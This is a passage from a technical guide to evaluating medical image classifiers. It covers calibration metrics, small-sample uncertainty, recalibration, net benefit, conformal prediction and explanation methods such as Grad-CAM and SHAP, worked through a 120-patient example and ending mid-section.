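The coefficient b is the calibration slope, which should be 1. Predictions are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and not extreme enough if it is above 1. To get the calibration intercept, which should be 0, the developers fix b at 1 and estimate a alone. A negative intercept means overestimation. For the example classifier, fitting the five groups gives a slope of 0.78 and an intercept of −0.12. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, had a slope of 0.93, so the spread of its predictions was about right, but its intercept of 0.81 meant that the probabilities were too low.

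The third level requires the predicted and observed frequencies to match at every probability, and developers check it with a calibration plot. The plot has the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis, so a perfect model follows the diagonal. Developers can plot groups, as in the table, or fit a smooth curve through the individual patients. Van Calster and colleagues prefer the curve because the look of a grouped plot depends on where the groups begin and end. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the grouped plot into one number:

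ECE = sum over groups of (patients in the group / all patients) × |average predicted probability − observed frequency|

The ECE for the five groups is 0.041, an average gap of about 4 percentage points. It measures the size of the errors but not their direction.

Papers often report the Brier score alongside it:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for a patient without it, so lower is better. If each patient had their group's average probability, the example classifier would score 0.146. A model that gave everyone the overall frequency of 33% would score 0.222. The Brier score reflects discrimination as well as calibration, and it depends heavily on prevalence. At the second hospital, where 5% of patients have the disease,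 a model that gave everyone 5% would score 0.048 without distinguishing between patients. Models can therefore be compared by Brier score only on the same patients.

The strictest level of calibration requires correct probabilities for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues call practically unachievable. Developers can move towards it by checking calibration in subgroups. Suppose the example classifier's probabilities added up to 32 cases on scanner A and 8 on scanner B, while the observed numbers were 28 and 12. The predicted and observed totals would both be 40, but the O/E would be 0.88 on scanner A and 1.50 on scanner B.

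### What 120 patients can show

All of these measures vary by chance. The number of cases among n patients with disease frequency π has a variance of nπ(1 − π). Dividing by the square of the expected number gives a relative variance of (1 − π)/(nπ), which is also approximately the variance of the logarithm of O/E. With 40 cases among 120 patients, the standard error of that logarithm is √(0.667/40), or 0.129. A perfectly calibrated model could therefore show an O/E between 0.78 and 1.29 (e^(±1.96 × 0.129)).

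That range is slightly too wide because the formula gives every patient the same risk. Some cohorts contain more high-risk patients than others, and a good classifier raises its expected count accordingly. The remaining variance is the sum of p(1 − p) over the patients' own probabilities. For a calibrated classifier with an AUC of 0.85, under the bell-curve assumption used for the sample sizes, this sum is about 17, so the standard deviation is 4.2 cases and the range narrows to 0.82 to 1.23. With either range, the developers could not rule out a model that overstates risk by 15%. On scanner B, with 12 cases, the simple formula gives 0.62 to 1.60, so even an O/E of 1.50 could be due to chance.

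The slope is no easier to estimate precisely. The validation study described earlier needs about 770 patients to estimate it to within 0.15. With 120 patients, the margin is about 0.38, so a perfectly calibrated model could have an estimated slope anywhere from 0.62 to 1.38. The example classifier's slope of 0.78 suggests it may be overconfident but doesn't establish that.

Chance also inflates the ECE. The observed frequency in a small group may be too high or too low, but the absolute value makes both errors positive, so they don't cancel out. Suppose the developers use ten groups of 12 patients, as many papers do. If the true probability in a group is p, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/12), and the average absolute error is about 0.8 times that. This error is 0.05 in a group with p = 5% and 0.115 in a group with p = 50%. Averaged over the probabilities that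 a perfectly calibrated classifier with an AUC of 0.85 would produce, it is 0.083, so the classifier would appear to be wrong by about 8 percentage points.

With five groups of 24, the same calculation gives 0.059. The example classifier's ECE of 0.041 is lower than a perfectly calibrated model would show on average, although its slope suggests miscalibration. Changing only the number of groups can make a model look better or worse.

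Van Calster and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients from a known model and evaluated that same model on them. Its average ECE was 0.033, close to the 0.034 that the calculation above predicts with ten groups. A version with 4 percentage points randomly added to or subtracted from most probabilities had an ECE of 0.036, only slightly higher than the true model's. The bias also appears in the ADNEX results. After recalibration the ECE was 0.017, but its 95% bootstrap interval of 0.019 to 0.050 excluded that estimate because each resampling added new noise.

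Developers can still make the ECE interpretable by simulating what a perfectly calibrated model would score. They draw a random outcome for each patient from the model's predicted probability, calculate the ECE, and repeat this a thousand times to see whether the real ECE is unusually high. The older Hosmer-Lemeshow test has a similar aim, but Van Calster and colleagues call it outdated because researchers with small samples often take a nonsignificant result as proof of good calibration.

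### How probabilities go wrong

In a small study, the most likely cause of a calibration slope below 1 is overfitting, which pushes probabilities too close to 0% and 100%. The AUC on new patients may fall only a little, because the model can still rank patients well while exaggerating the differences between their risks.

A change in prevalence shifts the probabilities in one direction. If patients with the disease look the same at both hospitals, and so do patients without it, the correction follows from Bayes' rule:

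new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new hospital / odds of disease at the old hospital)

In the example, the odds of disease are 1 to 2 at the first hospital and 1 to 19 at the second, so the developers should multiply the odds for every patient at the second hospital by 0.105. A patient scored at 25% then has a probability of 3%, as mentioned earlier. A patient needs an original score of about 76% to have a true probability of 25% at the second hospital. The correction works only if prevalence is all that differs between the hospitals, which is unlikely.

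#### Oversampling rare cases

Developers sometimes change the prevalence in the training data themselves. When few training patients have the disease, a classifier with a threshold of 50% may label almost everyone healthy, so developers often balance the data. Random oversampling duplicates diseased patients, random undersampling discards healthy ones, and SMOTE creates artificial diseased patients by interpolating between real ones.

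Balancing the example cohort would mean using each of the 40 diseased patients twice, which would double the odds of disease in the training data. A patient with a true probability of 14% would then get a prediction of 25% and cross the threshold. The hospital would in effect accept six false alarms per case instead of three.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested all three methods on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total. The proportion of positive outcomes ranged from about 2% to 35%. They retrained each model on data with equal numbers of positive and negative outcomes, then evaluated it on test data with the original proportions.

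| Method | Change in AUC compared with the original data |
|---|---|
| Random oversampling | −0.002 |
| Random undersampling | −0.004 (not significant) |
| SMOTE | −0.010 |

None of the methods improved discrimination, and Brier scores rose by 0.029 to 0.080. That is a large deterioration, because for an outcome with a frequency of 5%, predicting the average risk for everyone gives a Brier score of only 0.048. Andersen and colleagues also summarise two earlier simulation studies. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) found that balancing made logistic regression strongly overestimate the risk of the rarer outcome, and that moving the decision threshold achieved the same gain in sensitivity. Carriero and colleagues found similar overestimation with several machine-learning methods, and standard recalibration did not fully correct it.

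The ten datasets contained measurements and records, not scans, so the size of the effect may differ for image networks. But the mechanism should be the same, because a network also learns how common the disease is in its training data. Giving extra weight to diseased patients during training has much the same effect as duplicating them.

PROBAST+AI (Moons and colleagues) asks whether researchers who corrected for class imbalance during model development then recalibrated the model or its predictions. It also asks whether the evaluation used a dataset without such a correction. This second question matters because a balanced test set inflates the PPV and hides the overestimated risks that balancing the training data can cause.

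### Recalibration and the data it needs

Recalibration keeps the classifier unchanged and adds a small formula that converts its probabilities into better calibrated ones. To fit the formula, developers need patients with known outcomes who were not in the training data, because the classifier's probabilities for its training patients match their outcomes too closely to reveal the miscalibration.

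Platt scaling adjusts predictions with the same regression that defines the calibration slope. The developers estimate a and b, and the new log-odds are a + b × the old log-odds. For the example classifier, a is −0.18 and b is 0.78. This lowers a prediction of 88% to 80% and raises one of 2% to 4%, but 25% becomes 26%, so very few decisions at the hospital's threshold would change. Platt scaling has only two parameters, so 120 patients are enough to estimate them, though with a wide margin of error. It fails when the errors don't follow its S-shaped curve, for example when a model is accurate for most patients but too high for those with predictions in the middle of the range.

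Temperature scaling is the usual choice for neural networks. It divides all the log-odds by a single number, the temperature, and a temperature above 1 makes the predictions less extreme. Because it has only one parameter, it needs the least data. But in a two-class problem it leaves 50% at 50%, so it cannot correct a model whose predictions are too high or too low overall. To turn 25% into 3% at the second hospital, it would have to triple the log-odds. The patient whom the classifier scored at 76%, and whose true probability there is 25%, would then get 97%.

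Isotonic regression assumes only that the true probability never falls as the score rises. The algorithm sorts the patients by score and starts with their outcomes, 0 or 1. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, repeating this until the sequence never falls. Outcomes of 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. This can correct errors of almost any shape, but it overfits small samples. In this example, every future patient with a high score would get a probability of 100%. Developers usually use isotonic regression only with data from a thousand patients or more.

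Even the simplest correction, adjusting only the intercept, is uncertain in a small sample. If a new hospital with the original prevalence supplied 100 patients, the margin of error would be about 0.5 on the log-odds scale, so a corrected probability of 25% could really be anywhere from 17% to 36%.

Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX on the same 894 women they used to evaluate it, which guaranteed an O/E and a slope of exactly 1.000. They did this to illustrate how measures respond to recalibration, but reporting such figures as evidence of good calibration would be misleading. In the example cohort, the developers should repeat recalibration inside each outer fold, so that they evaluate it on patients who were not used to fit it.

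Lekadir and colleagues suggest recalibrating a tool at a new site and give fine-tuning (further training on local data) as their example. Fine-tuning changes the ranking of patients and can overfit a small local sample. A two-parameter correction cannot improve the AUC, but it is easier to estimate and document.

### Which measures to report

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the final version of a review by Van Calster and colleagues, recommends four things as essential: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with decision curve analysis, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease.

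They chose these partly by asking whether a measure is "proper", which means that on average no wrong set of probabilities can score better than the correct ones. Accuracy at a clinical threshold is not proper. In their simulation, the true model was 41% accurate at a threshold of 10%. A distorted model, which cut all probabilities below 50% to a tenth of their value and pushed the rest towards 100%, was 74% accurate. The distorted model scored higher because it labelled most people healthy, although a 10% threshold means that missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

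Net benefit includes that judgement:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the threshold and n the number of patients. At 25%, the example classifier's net benefit is 34/120 − (24/120 × 1/3), or 0.217, which is the net gain of 26 cases calculated earlier, divided by 120. The maximum is the prevalence, 0.333, for a classifier that finds every case without a false alarm. A decision curve repeats the calculation over the range of thresholds that doctors consider reasonable. Suppose the classifier's results at two other thresholds are as follows:

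| Threshold | Cases found | False alarms | Net benefit, classifier | Net benefit, everyone positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 42 | 0.278 | 0.259 |
| 25% | 34 | 24 | 0.217 | 0.111 |
| 50% | 27 | 11 | 0.133 | −0.333 |

Calling nobody positive always has a net benefit of 0. At a threshold of 10%, the classifier is hardly better than treating every patient as diseased, with a gap of about two cases in 120. If the next step were a cheap, harmless test, the hospital might as well give it to everyone. At 25% or 50%, the classifier is clearly better on these figures.

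Poor calibration lowers net benefit because it puts patients on the wrong side of the threshold. At the second hospital, the uncorrected classifier has a net benefit of −0.053, worse than not using it. The loss can also be small. Recalibrating ADNEX lowered its accuracy at the 10% threshold from 79% to 69% but barely changed its net benefit, from 0.443 to 0.444. The recalibrated model found more cancers and raised more false alarms, and the two almost balanced at the chosen exchange rate.

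*Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*, a review of models built on features from scans, includes the Brier score, the ECE and calibration curves in its minimum standards. It also asks for calibration by scanner, institution, age, sex and disease stage. Van Calster and colleagues consider the ECE acceptable but not essential, because it doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low. For a cohort of 120 they have the better case, since most of a reported ECE would be noise. A calibration plot with confidence intervals would make the uncertainty visible. In the example's top group, the classifier predicted 88% and the observed rate was 79%, with an interval from 60% to 91%. The radiomics review's request for results by scanner is sound in principle but needs far more patients.

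### Calibration of image classifiers

Papers on image networks often assess calibration using confidence, the probability that the network gives to the label it chose, rather than the probability of disease. They compare this confidence with accuracy. A patient with a predicted 20% probability of disease therefore counts as a "healthy" prediction with 80% confidence, and falls in the same group as a patient with a predicted 80% probability of disease.

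Calculating the expected calibration error (ECE) from a network's confidence in its predicted label can hide errors. Suppose a network overstates the probability of disease by 5 percentage points for everyone. Of the patients it scores at 20%, 15% have the disease, so its "healthy" label is right 85% of the time. Of the patients it scores at 80%, 75% have the disease, so its "disease" label is right 75% of the time. Its confidence is 80% for both labels. If the two groups are the same size, its overall accuracy is also 80%, so the ECE is zero. Developers of two-class classifiers should therefore measure calibration using the predicted probability of disease.

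*Uncertainty aware training to improve deep learning model calibration*, a paper on heart MRI scans, describes a well-calibrated model as one that is less confident when it is wrong and more confident when it is right. This desirable property also requires discrimination, because a model that gave every patient in the example cohort a probability of 33% would be well calibrated on average but equally confident about all of them. The paper also notes that researchers have paid little attention to training models for calibration, as opposed to correcting them afterwards.

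Much recent work starts from foundation models, large networks trained on huge general datasets and then adapted to a task. *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation* reports that these models' confidence often exceeds their accuracy when scans differ from the training data or lesions are complex. Networks first trained on medical images, or without labels, do somewhat better than those first trained on general images, but are still overconfident. Corrections such as label smoothing, which trains a network to aim for slightly less than 100% confidence, help only partly. A correction estimated at one hospital is fitted to that hospital's scans, but overconfidence is worst on scans that look different.

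### Uncertainty about one patient's probability

FUTURE-AI (Lekadir and colleagues) asks for calibrated uncertainty estimates that show users how confident to be in a result. This goes further than calibration across a group. Its practical steps mention estimates "per patient or data point" but do not prescribe a method.

A predicted probability expresses uncertainty about whether the patient is ill, but not how far the probability itself depends on which patients happened to be in the training data. The stability check described earlier measures that dependence, and Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, recommend reporting it as an interval. Their example is CRASH, a calculator for patients with traumatic brain injury. For one hypothetical 54-year-old, it estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months,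 with an interval of 48% to 69%. Every value in that interval means high risk, but if the interval had been 8% to 89%, the same 59% would be little use for a decision.

The researchers simulated models with one useful predictor and ten irrelevant ones to show the effect of sample size. They developed the models on samples of 50 to 5,000 people and tracked the predictions for nine individuals whose true risks were known. In the smaller samples, the uncertainty for one individual often covered the whole range from 0 to 1. The example cohort, with 120 patients, is similarly small.

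Uncertainty can also change the best estimate. Suppose a patient's central estimate is 20%, and the log-odds vary across bootstrap samples of the cohort with a standard deviation of 1.5. The interval is then 1% to 83%, and the average of the probabilities is 27%, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones lower it. Riley and colleagues prefer that average to the usual single estimate. Using it here would move the patient above the 25% threshold.

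Showing an interval is more useful when a doctor can order another scan or ignore the tool. If the doctor has to choose now between a biopsy and no biopsy, the average probability determines the better choice, regardless of the interval's width. Riley and colleagues accept that communicating uncertainty is difficult and not always appropriate. They quote a representative of patients with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, who wondered how reliable a consultant's figure of a 70% chance of survival could have been. The representative considered it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients that such predictions are uncertain, but acknowledged that some may not want to know.

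Calibrating such an interval is harder than calibrating a probability. A patient either has the disease or doesn't, so nobody can observe the true probability and check whether the interval contained it. Developers can test their method in simulations, where they know the true probability, but with real patients they can only check it on groups of patients.

### Ensembles and abstention

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task with different random seeds or different samples of the patients. Its prediction is the average of theirs, and their disagreement indicates how uncertain that prediction is.

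Suppose five networks all give patient A a probability of 50%, and give patient B 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%. Both averages are 50%, but they call for different responses. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a probability of 50% is 0.25, and it splits into two parts:

variance from the average probability = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between models

For patient A, all of the 0.25 comes from the first part, called aleatoric uncertainty. The scan is ambiguous for every network, so a different kind of test is more useful than a better network. For patient B, 0.15 comes from the first part and 0.10 from the second, called epistemic uncertainty, which more training data could reduce.

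Disagreement between networks doesn't reveal every unreliable prediction. Networks trained on the same 120 patients share the same gaps, so they may all be confidently wrong about a scan from an unfamiliar machine. If they differ only in their random seed, their disagreement also doesn't show how predictions would change with different training patients. Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute that needs less computation, runs one network many times with random parts switched off, and has the same limitation. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends reassessing uncertainty on external data and not assuming that one cut-off will suit every setting.

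Hospitals can use uncertainty estimates for abstention, where the tool gives no result and passes the patient to a person. *Artificial intelligence in oncology* describes systems that send highly uncertain cases to a senior clinician or for more tests. It adds that persistently high uncertainty in one group of patients may be a sign of bias. It also warns that models can be overconfident about patients with rare profiles, for whom abstention would be most useful.

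Suppose the example classifier abstains on the 24 patients in the middle group of the calibration table. Among the other 96, it finds 31 of 34 diseased patients, so its sensitivity rises from 85% to 91%. Specificity rises from 70% to 73%. However, 6 of the 24 patients it abstained on have the disease, so the classifier alone now finds only 78% of all 40 diseased patients, and the rest depend on the radiologist. A paper should therefore report the share of patients the classifier abstained on, how many of them had the disease, and how the error rate changes as it abstains on more patients. If the developers choose the cut-offs for abstaining from these same 120 patients, they are tuning on their test data again.

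### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes a promise that developers can check. It returns a set of labels, and the set contains the correct label for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. This share is called the coverage. For the example classifier, the simplest version works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on 80 of the 120 patients and set the other 40 aside as calibration patients.
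2. Give each calibration patient a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the predicted probability of disease is 30%, the score is 0.70 for a patient who has the disease and 0.30 for one who doesn't.
3. Sort the 40 scores from lowest to highest. Multiply 41 by 0.9, which gives 36.9, round up, and take the 37th score. Suppose it is 0.72.
4. For a new patient, include every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72, or 28%.

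With two classes, conformal prediction is in effect a rule for abstaining. A patient with an 85% probability of disease gets the set "disease", and a patient with 10% gets "healthy". A patient with 45% gets both labels, which is always correct but gives the doctor no answer. The method's usefulness depends on how many patients get a single label, so a study should report that number along with the coverage.

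The guarantee comes from the rank of the new patient's score. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 40, the new score is equally likely to fall in any of the 41 possible positions among theirs. The chance that it is no higher than the 37th-lowest score is therefore 37/41, or 90.2%. This holds for any classifier, even a badly calibrated or useless one, though a useless one would return both labels for most patients.

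#### Two meanings of "on average"

The 90% is an average over all the calibration groups that the developers might have drawn. They draw only one, and the 40 patients in it fix the cut-off for everyone who follows. The true coverage after that follows a Beta(37, 4) distribution, where 37 is the position of the chosen score and 4 is 41 minus 37. Its mean is 37/41, and its standard deviation is:

√[37 × 4 / (41² × 42)] = 0.046

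The coverage has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. It has a 42% chance of being below 90%, a 13% chance of being below 85%, and a 3% chance of being below 80%. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 point would take about 900 calibration patients.

The 90% is also an average over patients with and without the disease, and coverage can be much worse for one group. Suppose the developers apply the 28% rule to all 120 cross-validated predictions. Seven of the 40 diseased patients have a probability of disease below 28% and get the set "healthy". Five of the 80 healthy patients have a probability above 72% and get the set "disease". The sets include the true diagnosis for 108 of the 120 patients, or 90%, but for only 33 of the 40 diseased patients, or 83%. The gap in coverage can be extreme where the disease is rare. At the second hospital, a tool that returned "healthy" for everyone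 would have 95% coverage and miss every case.

Developers can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off for each class. The cut-off for including "disease" then comes only from the calibration patients who have the disease, about 13 of the 40. Since (13 + 1) × 0.9 rounds up to 13, the cut-off is the lowest predicted probability of disease among those 13 patients. If that probability were 4%, the set for every new patient at 4% or above would include "disease", and few patients would be cleared. With fewer than nine diseased calibration patients, the method can guarantee 90% coverage only by including "disease" in every set.

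Setting aside 40 patients also leaves only 80 for training and none for testing. Versions based on cross-validation use all 120 patients for both training and calibration, but for a 90% target, the mathematically guaranteed coverage is only about 80%, although coverage in practice is usually closer to 90%.

*Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* includes conformal prediction in its minimum standards and describes the method's coverage as guaranteed. The guarantee applies only while new patients resemble the calibration patients. If the hospital replaces scanner B, or uses the classifier at a clinic whose patients have earlier and subtler disease, the 28% cut-off may no longer give 90% coverage. Restoring that coverage requires recalibrating on a new set of patients with confirmed diagnoses from the new scanner or clinic.

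## Explanations: what is asked for and whether they work

A doctor can learn from a calibrated probability how likely the disease is, but not which features of the scan produced the number. Explanation methods are meant to identify those features, for example with a heatmap laid over the scan. None of the guidance documents requires them for every classifier, and the most popular methods often fail simple tests.

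### What the documents ask for

Lekadir and colleagues recommend that developers and users decide whether a tool needs explanations. Developers and users should also decide whether users want a description of the model's general behaviour or reasons for each result, choose a suitable method, and anticipate problems such as doctors relying too heavily on the tool. The guideline's examples treat explainability as unnecessary for software that outlines structures on a scan but "critical" for AI diagnosis, so they favour explanations for a tool like the example classifier.

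Developers who provide explanations should test them, first by computation and then with users. The computational tests measure how faithfully an explanation reflects the model and how sensitive it is to noise. The user tests measure satisfaction, confidence and clinical performance, and check whether the explanations make doctors too confident in wrong results.

The AI Act is less specific. Article 13, in the European Commission's current text, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe its capacity to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". A company could probably comply without any explanation feature if doctors could interpret the output from the system's stated accuracy and limits.

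*Article 86* of the Act gives people a narrow right to an explanation when a hospital or doctor bases a decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems listed in *Annex III*, which includes emergency triage but not ordinary diagnostic classifiers, so a patient whose disease the example classifier missed would have no claim under Article 86. A hospital that used a triage tool in its emergency department could meet the duty by explaining how staff used the score, without explaining how a neural network calculated it.

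European data protection law may separately give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, describes a long dispute over whether the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions amounts to a right to an explanation, and finds that opinion has shifted towards the view that it does. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this reading in February 2025. But the provision concerns decisions made by automated means, so it usually does not cover a diagnosis that a doctor makes after weighing a classifier's output.

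*Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the FDA wrote with the Canadian and British regulators, treats explainability as one part of transparency. The regulators define "logic" as information about how a device reached an output, and explainability as the degree to which a person can understand that logic. They see value in sharing the logic when it is "available and easily understood". They also recommend telling users about known biases, failure modes and poorly represented patient groups, which a company can do for any model.

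### How the main methods work

#### Heatmaps

Most explanations of image classifiers are heatmaps, also called saliency maps. The best known method is Grad-CAM, which works on convolutional networks:

1. Run the scan through the network and keep the output of the last convolutional layer. This is a stack of small grids, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position.
2. Calculate the gradient of the disease score with respect to every value in the grids, which is how much the score would change if that value rose slightly.
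3. Average the gradients over each grid to get one weight per grid.
4. Multiply each grid by its weight, add the grids together and replace negative totals with zero.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the scan and overlay it in colour.

If two grids have weights of 0.6 and −0.3, a position where their values are 2 and 1 scores 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 and appears bright. A position with values of 0.5 and 3 scores 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 and stays dark. The grids are too coarse to outline a small lesion. In a typical network, a scan 224 pixels wide becomes a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels.

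Other methods score individual pixels. A plain gradient map shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the classifier's score. SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the scan. Integrated gradients add up the gradients as the scan fades in from a blank image. Guided Backprop discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop result by the Grad-CAM map. XRAI scores whole regions instead of single pixels.

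All of these methods show which parts of an image affect the network's score, but not what the network responds to there. A bright patch over the lower left lung could mean that the network is responding to a tumour, pneumonia or a pacemaker wire.

#### SHAP values

SHAP divides a prediction among the features that produced it, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payment fairly among players. Suppose a version of the example classifier uses two features, a lesion's volume and its texture, and its average prediction is 33%. For a particular patient, the prediction is 53% using only volume, 38% using only texture, and 68% using both.

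Volume adds 20 percentage points if it is added first (33% to 53%) and 30 if it is added second (38% to 68%), so its SHAP value is the average, 25 points. Texture adds 5 points if added first and 15 if added second, so its value is 10. The two values sum to 35 points, the difference between the average prediction and this patient's.

Calculating exact SHAP values for ten features requires evaluating 1,024 combinations, so software usually approximates them. The software also has to replace missing features with something, and the choice of replacement affects the values. When two features are strongly correlated, it may fill in combinations that no real patient has. A SHAP value describes the model, not the disease, so a large value for texture does not mean that texture causes illness or even reliably indicates it. For images, software first has to group pixels into regions. *Fast Hierarchical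 Games for Image Explanations* (2021) makes the calculation manageable by dividing the image in stages and examining only the regions that contribute to the prediction.

#### Similar patients and altered scans

Example-based methods explain a result by showing the training scans closest to the new scan, based on the network's internal numbers. If the example classifier gives a patient a 45% probability of disease, the radiologist might see the five most similar training patients and their confirmed diagnoses. With only 120 patients, the closest match may not be very close, and it may be similar mainly because it came from the same scanner. Displaying other patients' scans also needs a legal basis.

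A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the patient's own scan that would get the opposite label. The difference between the two scans shows what would have to change for the classifier to switch labels. A second network usually generates the altered scan, so developers have to check that the scan looks realistic and that the network has not introduced unrelated changes.

#### Models that people can read directly

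Basile and colleagues recommend techniques that are easier to interpret from the start, such as regression and decision trees, as an alternative to explaining a complex model afterwards. A regression version of the example classifier might be:

log-odds of disease = −2.0 + 0.8 × volume + 1.1 × texture

Here the developers measure both features in standard deviations from the average. A patient with a volume of 1.5 and a texture of 0.5 has log-odds of −2.0 + 1.2 + 0.55 = −0.25, a probability of 44%. The formula is itself the explanation, so no separate method can misrepresent it. It has two predictors, about as many as 120 patients can support. However, a feature such as texture may mean little to a radiologist, even if the arithmetic is clear.

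Some image networks have a similar design. The one in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) computes its output as a weighted sum of contributions from small patches of the image, so the map of contributions comes directly from the prediction.

#### Written reasons

Vision-language models, which take images and produce text, can write a reason for a diagnosis, such as a nodule's irregular edges. Radiologists are used to explanations in this form. However, the text is a second output of the model, not a record of the calculation behind the diagnosis. A model that has learned from radiology reports can produce a fluent reason for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one.

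Developers can check written reasons by editing the scan. If they replace the nodule with normal tissue and the text still mentions irregular edges, the text does not depend on what is in the image. Lekadir and colleagues' examples of explanations are visual methods, feature importance and counterfactuals, not written reasons. The studies of clinicians described below did not test written reasons either, so their results may not apply to this kind of explanation.

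### Testing an explanation by computation

#### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that is still standard. If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. They replaced the parameters of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when the whole network was random.

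Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until each network had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed, while Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of the image. With integrated gradients, the direction of each pixel's effect changed but the object's outline remained visible. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken a map from a network trained on random labels for a genuine explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to edge detectors, which trace outlines without any training and can look just as convincing.

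*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that whether a saliency method passes the check depends on the task. In a photograph of one bird, there is little to highlight except the bird, whether or not the network has learned anything. The researchers therefore built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object in these images and passed the check, because its maps for trained and random networks were clearly different.

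Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence for a method, but failing it on the developers' own scans is a good reason to reject the method. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that methods that fail the test can score very well on other measures. The test has also been applied to newer networks. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, randomising the patch-based network changed its explanation maps considerably.

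#### Comparing heatmaps with expert annotations

Another test measures whether the heatmap covers the abnormality that experts marked. A common measure is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the heatmap and the experts' outline divided by the total area they cover together. If a heatmap highlights 300 pixels, an expert outlines 200, and they share 150, the result is 150/350, or 0.43.

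Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied four tests to eight heatmap methods on two chest X-ray datasets, one with 10,675 images, some showing a collapsed lung, and one with 14,863 images, some showing pneumonia. For comparison, they trained other networks to locate the disease. They measured how well the heatmaps overlapped the diseased area using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect match. They measured similarity between heatmaps with an index on which identical maps score 1.

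| Test | Collapsed lung, eight heatmap methods | Collapsed lung, locating network | Pneumonia, eight heatmap methods | Pneumonia, locating network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with expert marks | 0.02–0.22 | 0.40 | 0.16–0.52 | 0.60 |
| Similarity between two trainings of the same network | 0.18–0.64 | 0.98 | 0.27–0.84 | 0.80 |
| Similarity between two network designs | 0.17–0.49 | – | 0.18–0.75 | – |

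Arun and colleagues also averaged all the experts' marks in the development data into a single map and used it for every patient. Although this map does not use the patient's scan, only XRAI was significantly better than it in either dataset. XRAI also had the most similar maps across repeated trainings. But it failed the randomisation test in both datasets, so its maps were stable partly because they depended too little on the trained network.

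Arun and colleagues found that Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test in both datasets, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Arun and colleagues used different images and counted a method as passing if, after randomisation, a patient's map was less similar to the original than two different patients' maps typically were to each other. Developers who report that a method passed should therefore state the pass mark.

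*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared heatmaps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of radiologists on findings that were small or had complex shapes, and it located findings better when the network was more confident. Heatmaps are therefore least dependable for subtle disease and uncertain predictions, where doctors would need them most.

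*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a higher figure, an average intersection over union of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 images. The few lesions that the maps missed were typically under 3 mm across or low in contrast.

Low overlap may mean either that the heatmap misrepresents the network or that the network is using something other than the lesion. Developers need the randomisation and removal tests to help tell these apart.

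#### Removing the highlighted region

If the network's prediction depends on the highlighted region, removing that region should change the prediction. Suppose the example classifier gives a patient a 70% probability of disease. The developers cover the most highlighted 5% of the scan with a uniform grey patch, and the probability falls to 30%. When they instead cover a random region of the same size, it falls only to 67%. The larger drop for the highlighted region suggests that the heatmap marks an area the network uses.

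Testing an explanation by covering part of a scan with a grey patch can mislead because the network was not trained on such scans, and the patch itself may change the score. A patch can also reveal information, such as the tumour's size and position in Duong and colleagues' test. Filling the region with normal tissue from elsewhere in the scan is more realistic but takes more work.

#### Heatmaps from 120 scans and the random seed

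Developers can get different heatmaps for the same patient by changing only the random seed. Adebayo and colleagues use a model with two inputs to show how a gradient map follows from the parameters. If the model's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the map is (w₁, w₂).

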